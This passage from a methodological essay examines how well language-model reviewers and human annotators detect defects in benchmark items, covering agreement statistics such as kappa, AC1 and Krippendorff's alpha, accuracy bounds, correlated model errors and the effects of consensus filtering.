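When the researchers forced the tests for unflagged tasks to be loosened, 29% of failed patches also passed, but 96 of those 120 passes came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each of the five, and in four of them the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. This suggests that many of the 120 patches were wrong and passed only because the tests were weaker.

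In another comparison, the rewriting model did not see the flags and could leave the tests unchanged. It changed no tests on the 79 unflagged tasks that had failed patches to regrade. It loosened the tests for 82 of 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of the failed patches then passed. This is good evidence that the flags identify real problems, but it is not independent, because the model that rewrote the tests was also one of the two reviewers.

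### Looking for every kind of defect

BenchGuard compares all four parts of a task and reports any conflict among them. Its reports on ScienceAgentBench revealed 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including the wrong file name above. Annotators and nine subject experts had missed these defects when they reviewed the 102 tasks before release.

Tu and colleagues also ran BenchGuard on BIXBench Verified-50, a set of 50 biology tasks. Independent experts had already revised 17 of them, and the researchers split those revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models reviewed the tasks:

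| Model | Findings | Expert issues matched, of 24 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | $3.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | $2.31 |
| All five together | 383 | 20 | $14.38 |

BenchGuard matched 20 of the experts' 24 issues (83.3%) for under $15, but this took all five models and 383 findings, many of them duplicates. The best single model matched 54%. Counting only issues that at least two models found lowers the total to 15, and requiring three lowers it to 11. Tu and colleagues used another model to judge which findings matched the experts' issues. They checked its exact matches by hand and found no errors, but two other models given the same task counted 19 and 17 matches instead of 20.

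The number of findings is a poor guide to how many defects a set contains. Gemini 3.0 Flash reported almost three times as many findings as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tasks but matched only two more of the experts' issues. Across all five models, 272 findings matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted these in under an hour, classifying 112 as complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm and 48 as disputes over defensible scientific choices. Only 24 were strong candidates for further defects, and these concerned five tasks. All five models, but not the experts, noticed that the reference solution for one of these tasks drops two samples that the instruction never mentions.

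### Why confirmed discoveries cannot measure sensitivity

Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench from the task files alone. That is 83% of the confirmed defects that BenchGuard's own audit found, but the model's recall over all defects in the benchmark could be lower. If the benchmark has another 12 that no model noticed, the true figure is 10 of 24, or 42%. The authors' confirmation shows that the 12 findings were right, but not how many defects the audit missed. Tu and colleagues therefore call the 12 a set of confirmed discoveries and do not claim to measure recall with it.

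The BIXBench figure is better evidence because the experts compiled their list independently of BenchGuard, though the dropped samples show that this list is incomplete too. By contrast, Buchanan and colleagues' auditors found 71% of the defects fixed in the repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the choice of what to fix was partly based on their audit.

The cleanest way to measure sensitivity is to have people check the unflagged items too. Buchanan and colleagues did this for 34 tasks drawn at random from a collection in development. Their auditors, which can also run the reference solution, flagged 14 tasks. People confirmed 12 of those and found three defects the auditors had missed. If those defects were in three different unflagged tasks, and no other unflagged task was defective, sensitivity was 12 of 15, or 80%, but the margin of error is wide because the sample is small.

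### A flag for the wrong reason

The same check found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. The auditors had missed both bugs but flagged some of the affected tasks for other reasons. Their sensitivity depends heavily on whether those flags count as detections.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Jongwon Park, 2026) introduces Task Verification Bench, which tests auditors on coding tasks whose maintainers later acknowledged a defect. The auditor sees only the original version of each task and gets credit only if it identifies the acknowledged defect. Counting any flag on a defective task as a detection overstated sensitivity by up to 54 percentage points. Under that looser rule, an auditor that flagged every task would score 100%. One that flagged nine of ten defective tasks but explained only four of the defects correctly would score 90%, instead of 40%.

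With the stricter count, GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the set of tasks. Other results that compare the model's stated cause with the known one are similar. BenchGuard's single models matched 33% to 54% of the experts' issues on BIXBench. The auditor built by Wang and colleagues matched 63% of the same issues, and 67% of those that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had fixed. A single model seems to name the right cause for between a third and two thirds of the defects that other people have identified.

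Aggarwal and Hu count flags without checking the models' explanations, so their 89% may include tasks that the models flagged because of a harmless detail. This is less likely than in a general audit, because the models check for only one kind of defect and rarely flag sound tasks.

Only the stricter count matters to a team that wants to repair its items, since a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair. If a team discards every flagged item instead, the looser count is closer to what it needs, as long as the false-flag rate is low.

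### Leniency

Some model reviewers approve almost everything. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items* (Kim, Khalil and Shin, 2025), one expert and four OpenAI models rated 18 AI-written questions for seventh and eighth graders, using the same guidelines and three-point scale. The models rated most questions as satisfactory and hardly ever gave the lowest score, while on several aspects the expert gave it to 11% of the questions. One model, o3-mini, gave the same score to the answer choices of all 18 questions.

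The expert commented on flaws that the models tended to overlook. Some questions used vague scientific jargon, one had an answer that appeared word for word in the passage, and others presented a culturally contested idea one-sidedly. The study is small, and its single expert may have been unusually strict. The models are now old, and each rated the questions only once. But unlike most of the larger studies, this one tested reviewers on questions that a model had written.

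Language models are not always lenient, however. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), models graded university-level mathematical proofs. Some were far more generous than human experts, while others graded complex analysis proofs more harshly than the experts did. GPT-6.1 Sol was too harsh on coding tests.

The form of the request may also matter. Kim and colleagues asked for a general rating, which a model can give without looking for anything in particular. Balepur and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of 19 rules of question writing, with examples of questions that break the rule and follow it. On questions from real student exams, this produced the opposite problem, too many false flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human labels 86% of the time, but a reviewer that never reported a flaw would have agreed 93% of the time, because violations were rare. The published figures imply that Gemini caught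 about 60% of the violations and that about 70% of its flags were wrong.

### What reading tends to miss

A model reviewer can't recognise a false statement if it doesn't know the relevant fact. One of the three defects that Buchanan and colleagues' auditors missed was a wrong reference answer in a biology question. Reviewers can also miss problems that depend on specialist conventions. On BIXBench, all five models missed that the phrase "frequency ratio" was ambiguous, although its meaning changes what the agent has to calculate. People who work in the field are the best reviewers for such items, but model review is meant to save their time.

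Other faults show up only when the item runs. Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks twice, once using only the task files and once also using records of agents' attempts and test results. On average, the file-only audit caught about 53% of the major issues that the fuller audit reported. The extra findings included real faults. When people checked 25 major issues from the fuller audit of SWE-bench Verified, they upheld 92%, compared with 73% of 56 major issues from file-only audits of 12 benchmarks.

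Recorded test output can also expose a fault in code that many items share. *VerifierBench* (2026) excludes 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that reads the test results counts skipped tests as passes. A reviewer that sees only one task's instruction and tests cannot discover this. It also cannot tell from the files that a website or software package has changed since the author wrote the task. Buchanan and colleagues rely on replaying the reference solution to find tasks broken in this way, because cheaper auditors agreed poorly on which ones they were (kappa of 0.21 to 0.41).

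Letting the reviewer run code doesn't fully solve the problem. When Park gave GPT-5.4 access to the test system, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake.

A reviewer can also misread an item in the same way as the model that wrote it. If an instruction has two reasonable meanings and both models choose the same one, the key will look correct and the wording clear. Buchanan and colleagues' auditors also missed a question with two plausible answers. The risk is presumably greatest when a model reviews its own items. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a related bias in scoring feedback on students' work. Compared with human experts, models gave higher scores to their own feedback and lower scores to teaching assistants' feedback. Using a different model as reviewer avoids self-preference, but it exposes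 a misreading only if the second model reads the item differently.

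## What agreement between annotators guarantees

Most tests of model reviewers treat human verdicts as the truth. Researchers usually defend those verdicts by having two or more people label the same items separately and reporting how often the labels match. Matching labels show that the judgement is repeatable, but it can still be wrong because different people can make the same mistake.

### Four measures of agreement

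Suppose two people each mark the same n items "defective" or "sound". Both flag a items as defective, only the first person flags b, only the second flags c, and neither flags d. The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, A = (a + d)/n.

Two people who guess will agree on some items, so other measures correct for chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have the form (A − E)/(1 − E), where E is the agreement expected by chance. 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement is what chance would produce. They use different formulas for E. Let p be the share of items the first person flags, q the share the second person flags, and m the average of p and q.

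- For Cohen's kappa, E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is how often two people would agree if they flagged items at those rates but picked them at random.
- For Gwet's AC1, E = 2m(1 − m). Gwet assumes that people guess only on hard items, and treats lopsided labels as a sign that there were few of those.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares the number of disagreements with the number expected if someone shuffled all 2n labels and dealt them out in pairs. If F of the labels are "defective" and S are "sound", alpha = 1 − (2n − 1)(b + c)/(F × S). Other versions of alpha handle more raters, missing labels and rating scales.

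The measures can differ widely when defects are rare. Here are two invented sets of 100 items:

| | Many defects | Few defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 89 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the second set, each person flags 6% of the items. Random flagging at that rate would produce 89% agreement, so kappa is low even though the two people agree on 90% of the items. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which describes a system for analysing court judgments, calls this the kappa paradox and credits it to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 on some samples because one annotator gave every item the same label, although percent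 agreement and AC1 stayed high.

Some researchers therefore prefer AC1. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses it because kappa would drop sharply on data where one label dominates. But the low kappa in the table shows that the two people hardly agree on which items are defective. They flagged 11 items between them and agreed on only one. AC1 is high because they agree that most items are sound.

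Neither kappa nor AC1 is a corrected version of the other. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement; it is calculated from a model of how people would label without any real agreement. The paper cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who stress that replacing kappa with AC1 changes that model. A team that reports the four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they want.

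### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers describe kappa with a verbal label. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users object to their answers, reports "substantial" agreement between its model judge and a human annotator, with an overall kappa of 0.67. The label comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted consistent wording for an example about diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

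The other common threshold, 0.8, comes from the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff. In his textbook on content analysis, he advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. He and his co-authors had adopted the rule as a working policy in a 1969 study. He also advises choosing the standard according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be.

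Later guides often leave out these qualifications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. Nobody derived these numbers from an error rate. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement in the second invented set is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement does limit how accurate two people can be. Suppose every item really is either defective or sound. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they are both right on a share r of the items, their mean accuracy is r + (1 − A)/2. Since r can be anything from 0 to A,

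(1 − A)/2 ≤ mean accuracy ≤ (1 + A)/2

Agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on their mean accuracy but guarantees almost no minimum. At 90% agreement, mean accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, and at 100% agreement, anywhere from 0% to 100%.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between experts to build alarms that need no answer key. If two experts disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree completely, there is no alarm even when both are wrong. The paper notes that people comparing chatbot answers for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, agreed about 80% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, their average accuracy was at most 90%.

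A similar ceiling exists for larger panels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the annotators' mean accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average pairwise agreement, including each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that an annotator is no less likely to be right when another is right. For a large panel whose members agree with each other 70% of the time, the ceiling is about 84%.

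Getting from agreement to a single estimate of accuracy takes further assumptions. Suppose that both people have the same accuracy x and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = x² + (1 − x)²

At 90% agreement, x is 94.7%. The equation has a second solution, 5.3%, so this estimate also assumes that the annotators do better than chance.

The estimate depends entirely on the two people making errors independently. At 90% agreement, their mean accuracy is 95% minus the share of items that both get wrong. If their errors are independent, that share is 0.3%. If instead one item in ten misleads both people into the same wrong answer, mean accuracy is at most 85%, while agreement is still 90%.

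Such traps are easy to set by accident. In the refund task described earlier, a model counted a 30-day limit from delivery instead of purchase. If the annotators' guidelines contain the same mistake, every annotator who follows them will approve the wrong key. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes random errors, which vary when people repeat the task and so lower agreement, from systematic errors, which recur and which agreement measures are not designed to detect. Annotators can also all overlook the same problem. Three people screened each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet model reviewers later flagged 23% of the tasks.

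### An audit of 146 AI-written items

In *BenchBench* by Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), language models wrote 16,669 test questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Two people audited a sample of 150, and both fully labelled 146 of them. They agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw for 97.3% of the items, with an alpha of 0.32. Five items received a flag from at least one auditor.

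These figures determine most of the underlying table. Agreement of 97.3% means the two auditors agreed on 142 items and disagreed on 4. They flagged five items between them, so they must have both flagged the remaining one.

| | Items |
|---|---|
| Both flagged | 1 |
| Only one flagged | 4 |
| Neither flagged | 141 |

There were 6 "flawed" labels and 286 "not flawed" labels, so alpha is 1 − (291 × 4)/(6 × 286) = 0.32, which matches the published value. The same table gives an AC1 of 0.97.

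A high AC1 doesn't guarantee that both auditors read the items. If one had approved all 146 without reading them and the other had flagged four, agreement would still have been 97.3% and AC1 0.97, but kappa would have been 0. The real auditors agreed that one item was flawed, and their kappa of about 0.32 indicates more overlap than chance would produce. But one shared flag is weak evidence that either of them can find flawed items reliably.

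A technique from ecology called capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws both auditors missed. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here the first auditor's flags are the marks. If the second auditor catches a third of the flaws that the first found, she has presumably caught a third of all the flaws. The estimated total is therefore

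(first auditor's flags × second auditor's flags) / flags in common

Zheng and colleagues do not report such an estimate, so this one is calculated from their figures. They also don't say which auditor flagged each of the four items that only one auditor flagged. If each auditor flagged two of them, each flagged three items in all, and the estimate is 3 × 3/1 = 9 flawed items, including four that both missed. A split of three and one gives 8, and a split of four and none gives 5. Flawed items would then make up between 3.4% and 6.2% of the sample.

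This estimate assumes that every flag is correct, that the auditors work independently, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both auditors will tend to notice the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. False flags usually make it too high. The estimate also depends heavily on the single item both auditors flagged, because without it the formula would divide by zero.

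The auditors also rated each item from 1 to 5 on four qualities, but their agreement was about chance or worse. Alpha was 0.02 for the correctness of the key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for solvability and −0.88 for ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to auditors using the scale differently and to ratings clustering near the top, and they use the ratings only as qualitative notes. An alpha near −1 would result if one auditor always gave a 4 and the other always a 5, which would be harmless. It could also result if one auditor took a 5 for ambiguity to mean "clear" and the other took it to mean "ambiguous".

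### When a judge matches human agreement

Researchers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agreement between its judges and experts lies within the range of agreement between pairs of experts, and concludes that this supports using the judges at scale. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

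Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, apply the argument where human agreement is low. They test whether models abandon a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments, and they use GPT-4o to judge whether the model did so in each response. Two people also labelled 30 of the responses. Kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and the people. They infer that most of the error comes from ambiguous cases rather than from a systematic failure of the judge.

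The argument assumes that the human labels are a good standard. But the two annotators disagreed on 9 of the 30 responses, so their mean accuracy was at most 85% and could have been much lower. A judge that matches them is about as reliable as they are, which may not be reliable enough.

Comparing a judge's kappa with the human kappa also assumes that the human kappa is stable. With only 30 responses, a rough 95% interval for it runs from 0.06 to 0.73. It also depends on who the annotators are. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between the author and one clinician, but only 0.47 between two independent clinicians. A judge with a kappa of 0.6 would look poor compared with the first pair but excellent compared with the second. The study sensibly uses the independent clinicians as its main reference, because a majority vote would mostly have followed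 the author.

A judge's agreement with humans must also be measured in the same way as the humans' agreement with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge choosing the more persuasive of two arguments matched the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed only 56% of the time. But a majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so a typical person would also agree with it more often than with another individual. If the annotators' errors were independent, 56% agreement would imply that a typical annotator is right about 67% of the time and would match the majority of a large panel about as often. Most of the judge's apparent 16-point advantage could therefore come from comparing it with a majority instead of an individual.

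Comparing different samples can mislead in the same way. Alnasser and colleagues used a judge to label, among other things, whether a model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim after a user objected. On this task, the judge's kappa with one annotator was 0.52 on 320 responses, close to the kappa of 0.54 between two annotators on 100 of those responses. The two annotators agreed on 69 of the 100, but the judge gave their shared label on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). Even if it had matched one of them on every response where they disagreed, its average agreement with the two would have been only 46.5%, compared with their 69% agreement with each other. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four labels into "kept" and "dropped", the judge matched the shared label 85.2% of the time. The judge is therefore usable for separating "kept" from "dropped", but not for assigning the four original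 labels.

A final assumption is that the judge makes the same kinds of errors as people. Elangovan and colleagues tested this with Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels each. Alpha was similar overall, at 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority and the model, but the model did best relative to people on the items people disagreed on. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, its alpha with them was only 0.83. On a similar set, SNLI, it contradicted a unanimous panel on 20% of the items.

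Selecting unanimous items fixes the human alpha at 1.00, so a sixth person would probably fall short of it too. The useful result is the 20% error rate on apparently clear questions, which the overall comparison had hidden. The model is old, but an overall comparison can hide a newer model's errors too, because noisy human labels lower the standard the model has to meet.

### The best case for human parity

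*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defence of the parity argument. Many tasks, such as rating the quality of a summary, have no answer key apart from human judgement, so the practical question is whether a model can replace one more person from the same pool. An earlier method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each annotator in turn and accepts it if it does well enough against at least half of them. That method requires the same people to label every item, while AltRA-Test needs at least three labels per item, which can come from anyone.

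AltRA-Test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, each with three human labels. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the test can show, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to about 0.56.

This standard is demanding. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models met it in 71 of 201 combinations. On a dataset about loneliness, where alpha among the human annotators was 0.90, every model failed, and the best one lowered it to 0.61.

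There is also evidence that passing reflects accuracy. One dataset, of small photographs, has an answer key. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Parity can therefore be good evidence of accuracy when a study has enough items, compares like with like, and uses accurate annotators (these were 94% accurate).

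However, the test cannot show that the people are right. A bias that the model shares with them raises agreement, and Omar and colleagues call this a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. In their simulations of a shared bias, models noisier than people still rarely passed. They also recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can begin to pass when alpha falls below 0.1. This threshold comes from a measured failure, unlike the grades of Landis and Koch. Human alpha in Au and Noronha's study is above the threshold, but the study has two labels per item instead of three and only 30 items, when about 100 are often needed.

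Very low human agreement also makes a judge's failures hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.09. Each model judge's correlation with the average human rating was between 0.16 and 0.33, and the study warns against replacing people with such judges. But the average of three ratings this noisy is a poor measure of the raters' shared view. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, even a judge that matched that shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average rating.

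### When there is no single right answer

Annotators can also disagree because they hold different standards. For the behavioural prompt in which a user wants congratulations for stopping a medicine, one annotator may accept a warm reply that adds a warning, while another thinks any praise is harmful. If neither is mistaken, their accuracy is undefined and the bounds above do not apply. A majority vote then shows only which standard is more common among the annotators.

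When annotators fall into groups with different views, a judge can pass a parity test by siding with the larger group. In Omar and colleagues' simulations of two such groups, models that followed the larger group often passed, while models that followed the smaller one rarely did if the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test within each group. If the groups are unknown, they offer a stricter version that also rejects a model for making the labels more uniform than people's. Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the spread of human ratings with that of the model's ratings, instead of reducing each to one label.

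Disagreement can also expose a defect in the item. If competent readers give different answers to a factual question, the wording may be ambiguous or several options may be correct, as in the earlier question about plant survival. Taking the majority answer as the key would hide the defect, so a team should read the dissenting annotators' comments before choosing a key.

### Modelling the annotators' errors

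Instead of summarising agreement in one number, a statistical model can estimate how often each annotator is wrong. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. For yes/no labels, it assumes that each item has a hidden true label and that each annotator has a fixed sensitivity and false-flag rate. It estimates these together:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's sensitivity and false-flag rate from those guesses.
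3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is defective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 5% of items are defective. Annotator 1 catches 80% of the defects but also flags 20% of sound items. Annotator 2 catches only 50% but flags just 1% of sound items. The model gives these probabilities:

| Who flags the item | Probability that it is defective |
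|---|---|
| Both | 91% |
| Only annotator 2 | 40% |
| Only annotator 1 | 10% |
| Neither | 0.7% |

An agreement score would count both middle rows the same way, as disagreements. Under the model, an item flagged only by annotator 2 is much more worth rechecking than one flagged only by annotator 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, compare this kind of model with conventional agreement measures on a task where people label word senses. They conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good data. Combined labels can be accurate even when agreement is low. If 25 people each label an item with 70% accuracy and independent errors, any two agree only 58% of the time, but the majority is right about 98% of the time. High agreement is not sufficient because people may agree on the same wrong label.

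Without other information, the model needs at least three annotators per item. Yes/no labels from two annotators give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the defect rate and two error rates for each annotator. With three annotators, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. The BenchBench audit had only two auditors, so their accuracy cannot be estimated from its labels alone. Capture-recapture avoids this problem by assuming that neither auditor makes false flags, which leaves three unknowns.

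Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. If they all misread an item in the same way, the model counts their agreement as evidence that they are right and raises its estimate of their accuracy. A team can guard against this by mixing in items with known defects, such as sound items whose answer key it has deliberately changed. The share of these defects that annotators catch directly measures their sensitivity to that kind of defect, even if they all miss the same ones.

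## Agreement among models and the errors they share

Querying several language models costs little, so teams often ask a few of them about each item and treat agreement as a sign that the item is sound. But language models often make the same mistakes, and agreement is weak evidence when they do, as it is with human annotators who share errors.

### Reviewing an item and answering it

"Model agreement" can mean two different practices. In one, several models read the item, usually with its answer key, and each judges whether it has a defect. If none reports a defect, the item probably lacks the faults these models can notice by reading. In the other, several models answer the question without seeing the key, and a program checks whether their most common answer matches it. A match supports the key, while a mismatch can mean that the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the problem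 is too hard for most of the models.

Having models answer an item without seeing its key tests the key better than asking them to review it, because a reviewer that sees the key may simply accept it. But this tests only the key. A panel can agree with the key even when the scorer rejects a correct answer written as "$7.00" or the item's subject has nothing to do with the intended construct.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence for this method. Four models from different companies each solved the same problems once. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and those answers were right in 99.5% of cases. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. The GPQA figure is rough because the published rates imply just 26 unanimous answers, 6 of them wrong.

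Liu inspected the six mistakes. In two, the models were right and the grader did not recognise the format of their answer. In the other four, all the models made the same assumption. For example, they all gave an energy per mole where the key gives it per gram. Unless the question asked for the value per gram, that is a defect in the item and not a mistake by the models.

### How many reviewers a panel is worth

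If three model reviewers each miss 10% of defects and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of defects (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of the defects each reviewer misses are also missed by the other two, all three will miss about 5%, or fifty times as many. Adding a fourth reviewer that misses the same defects would hardly lower that rate.

A common way to express this is the effective number of reviewers. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

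k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

To find r, a team records which items each reviewer got wrong and calculates the correlation between each pair of records. A value of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the reviewers are wrong on exactly the same items. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/r, which here is 2.

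The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as the average of k correlated votes. It does not give the chance that every reviewer misses a defect. In the example with three reviewers, r is about 0.47 and the effective number is 1.5. Putting 1.5 independent reviewers into the first calculation gives a joint miss rate of about 3%, but the true rate is 5%. Using the formula also requires items with known answers, because without them nobody can tell which verdicts were errors.

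### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is normal for any test-takers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

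*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity, CAPA, has the same form as kappa, (A − E)/(1 − E). A is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each option. E is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as those two and spread their wrong answers evenly.

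*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) confirms that strong models share many errors. In the study, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5.

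*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. On 1,000 items, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Panels of people were about twice as independent. However, Kohli takes the majority label of 100 human annotators as the truth, so a model that repeats a mistake most annotators made is counted as correct.

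Wrong labels could explain part of the overlap in strong models' errors. When a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose that 4% of the labels in a set of two-way choices are wrong, and that the judges' real mistakes are independent. If each judge matched the labels 92% of the time, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.43, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. They tested the effect of flipping some labels at random, but only on the ten weaker judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter. Several studies have found that stronger models share more errors, but it is uncertain how many more.

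None of these studies asked models to look for defects in test items, but Tu and colleagues' audit of 50 biology tasks, described earlier, allows a rough check of whether models miss the same ones. Each of its five models matched between 8 and 13 of the experts' 24 issues. If the models had missed issues independently, all five would have missed about one issue in common, but they missed four.

### What filtering by consensus does to a test

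Some teams use model agreement to decide which items enter a test. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions with answer keys, and the team keeps only those where the majority answer from a panel of models matches the key. Suppose also that 100 keys are wrong, 60 because the writer made a slip that other models rarely repeat and 40 because of a misconception that most models share. The filter would then remove most of the 60 questions but keep most of the 40.

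| Type of item | Written | Majority matches the key | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ordinary | 700 | 95% | 665 |
| Sound, hard | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Wrong key, writer's slip | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Wrong key, shared misconception | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 764 |

The filter cuts the defect rate from 10% to 5.1%, but it discards 70% of the hard items. Of the 39 wrong keys that remain, 36 reflect misconceptions the models share, so a second panel of similar models would probably approve them too.

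The filter also favours models that answer as the panel does. On the filtered test, a model that always gives the panel's majority answer scores 100%, while a model that answers every item correctly scores 94.9%, because 39 items have wrong keys. The filter has reversed their order, since the first would have scored 76% on the unfiltered test and the second 90%.

Real pipelines use similar rules. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025) builds mathematics questions from true statements and altered, supposedly false ones. Several models judge each altered statement several times, and the pipeline keeps the statement only if more than half of the verdicts are "false". This removes altered statements that are actually true, but also false ones with subtle errors that the models usually miss. The paper calls the verdicts independent, although many come from the same model. *SPARQ* (2025) labels a generated problem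 valid if a second model reaches the intended answer, so a sound problem that the second model gets wrong counts as invalid.

A rise in scores after filtering does not show whether the filter removed flawed items or hard but sound ones. *STaD* (2026) filtered a set of hard mathematics problems from 1,324 down to 773, and one model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 46.4%. The paper takes this as a sign that the removed problems were mostly ambiguous or noisy, but removing hard, sound problems would also have raised accuracy.

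The opposite filter, which discards questions that models answer correctly, tends to keep bad items, because models rarely match a wrong key unless they share the mistake behind it. *HeurekaBench* (2026) discards multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer correctly, to keep models from answering out of general knowledge. In the example above, keeping only the 236 mismatches would give a test with 61 wrong keys, or 26%. *HeurekaBench* rightly follows its filter with a manual check. An expert who read the 236 mismatches would find 61 of the 100 wrong keys and could return the other 175 items to the test, including 140 hard ones.

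### The ratings of SPM-Bench

*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) relied on the first kind of agreement. Its automated pipeline produced 2,703 questions about microscope images from scientific papers. Four models from four companies rated 200 of the questions from 1 to 5 on scientific accuracy, clarity, quality of the options, correctness of the answer, and overall quality. The paper reports an average of 4.08 and calls this strong evidence that the questions are of near-expert quality. But its table gives the four models' averages as 4.10, 3.86, 4.47 and 4.71, which makes the overall average about 4.3.

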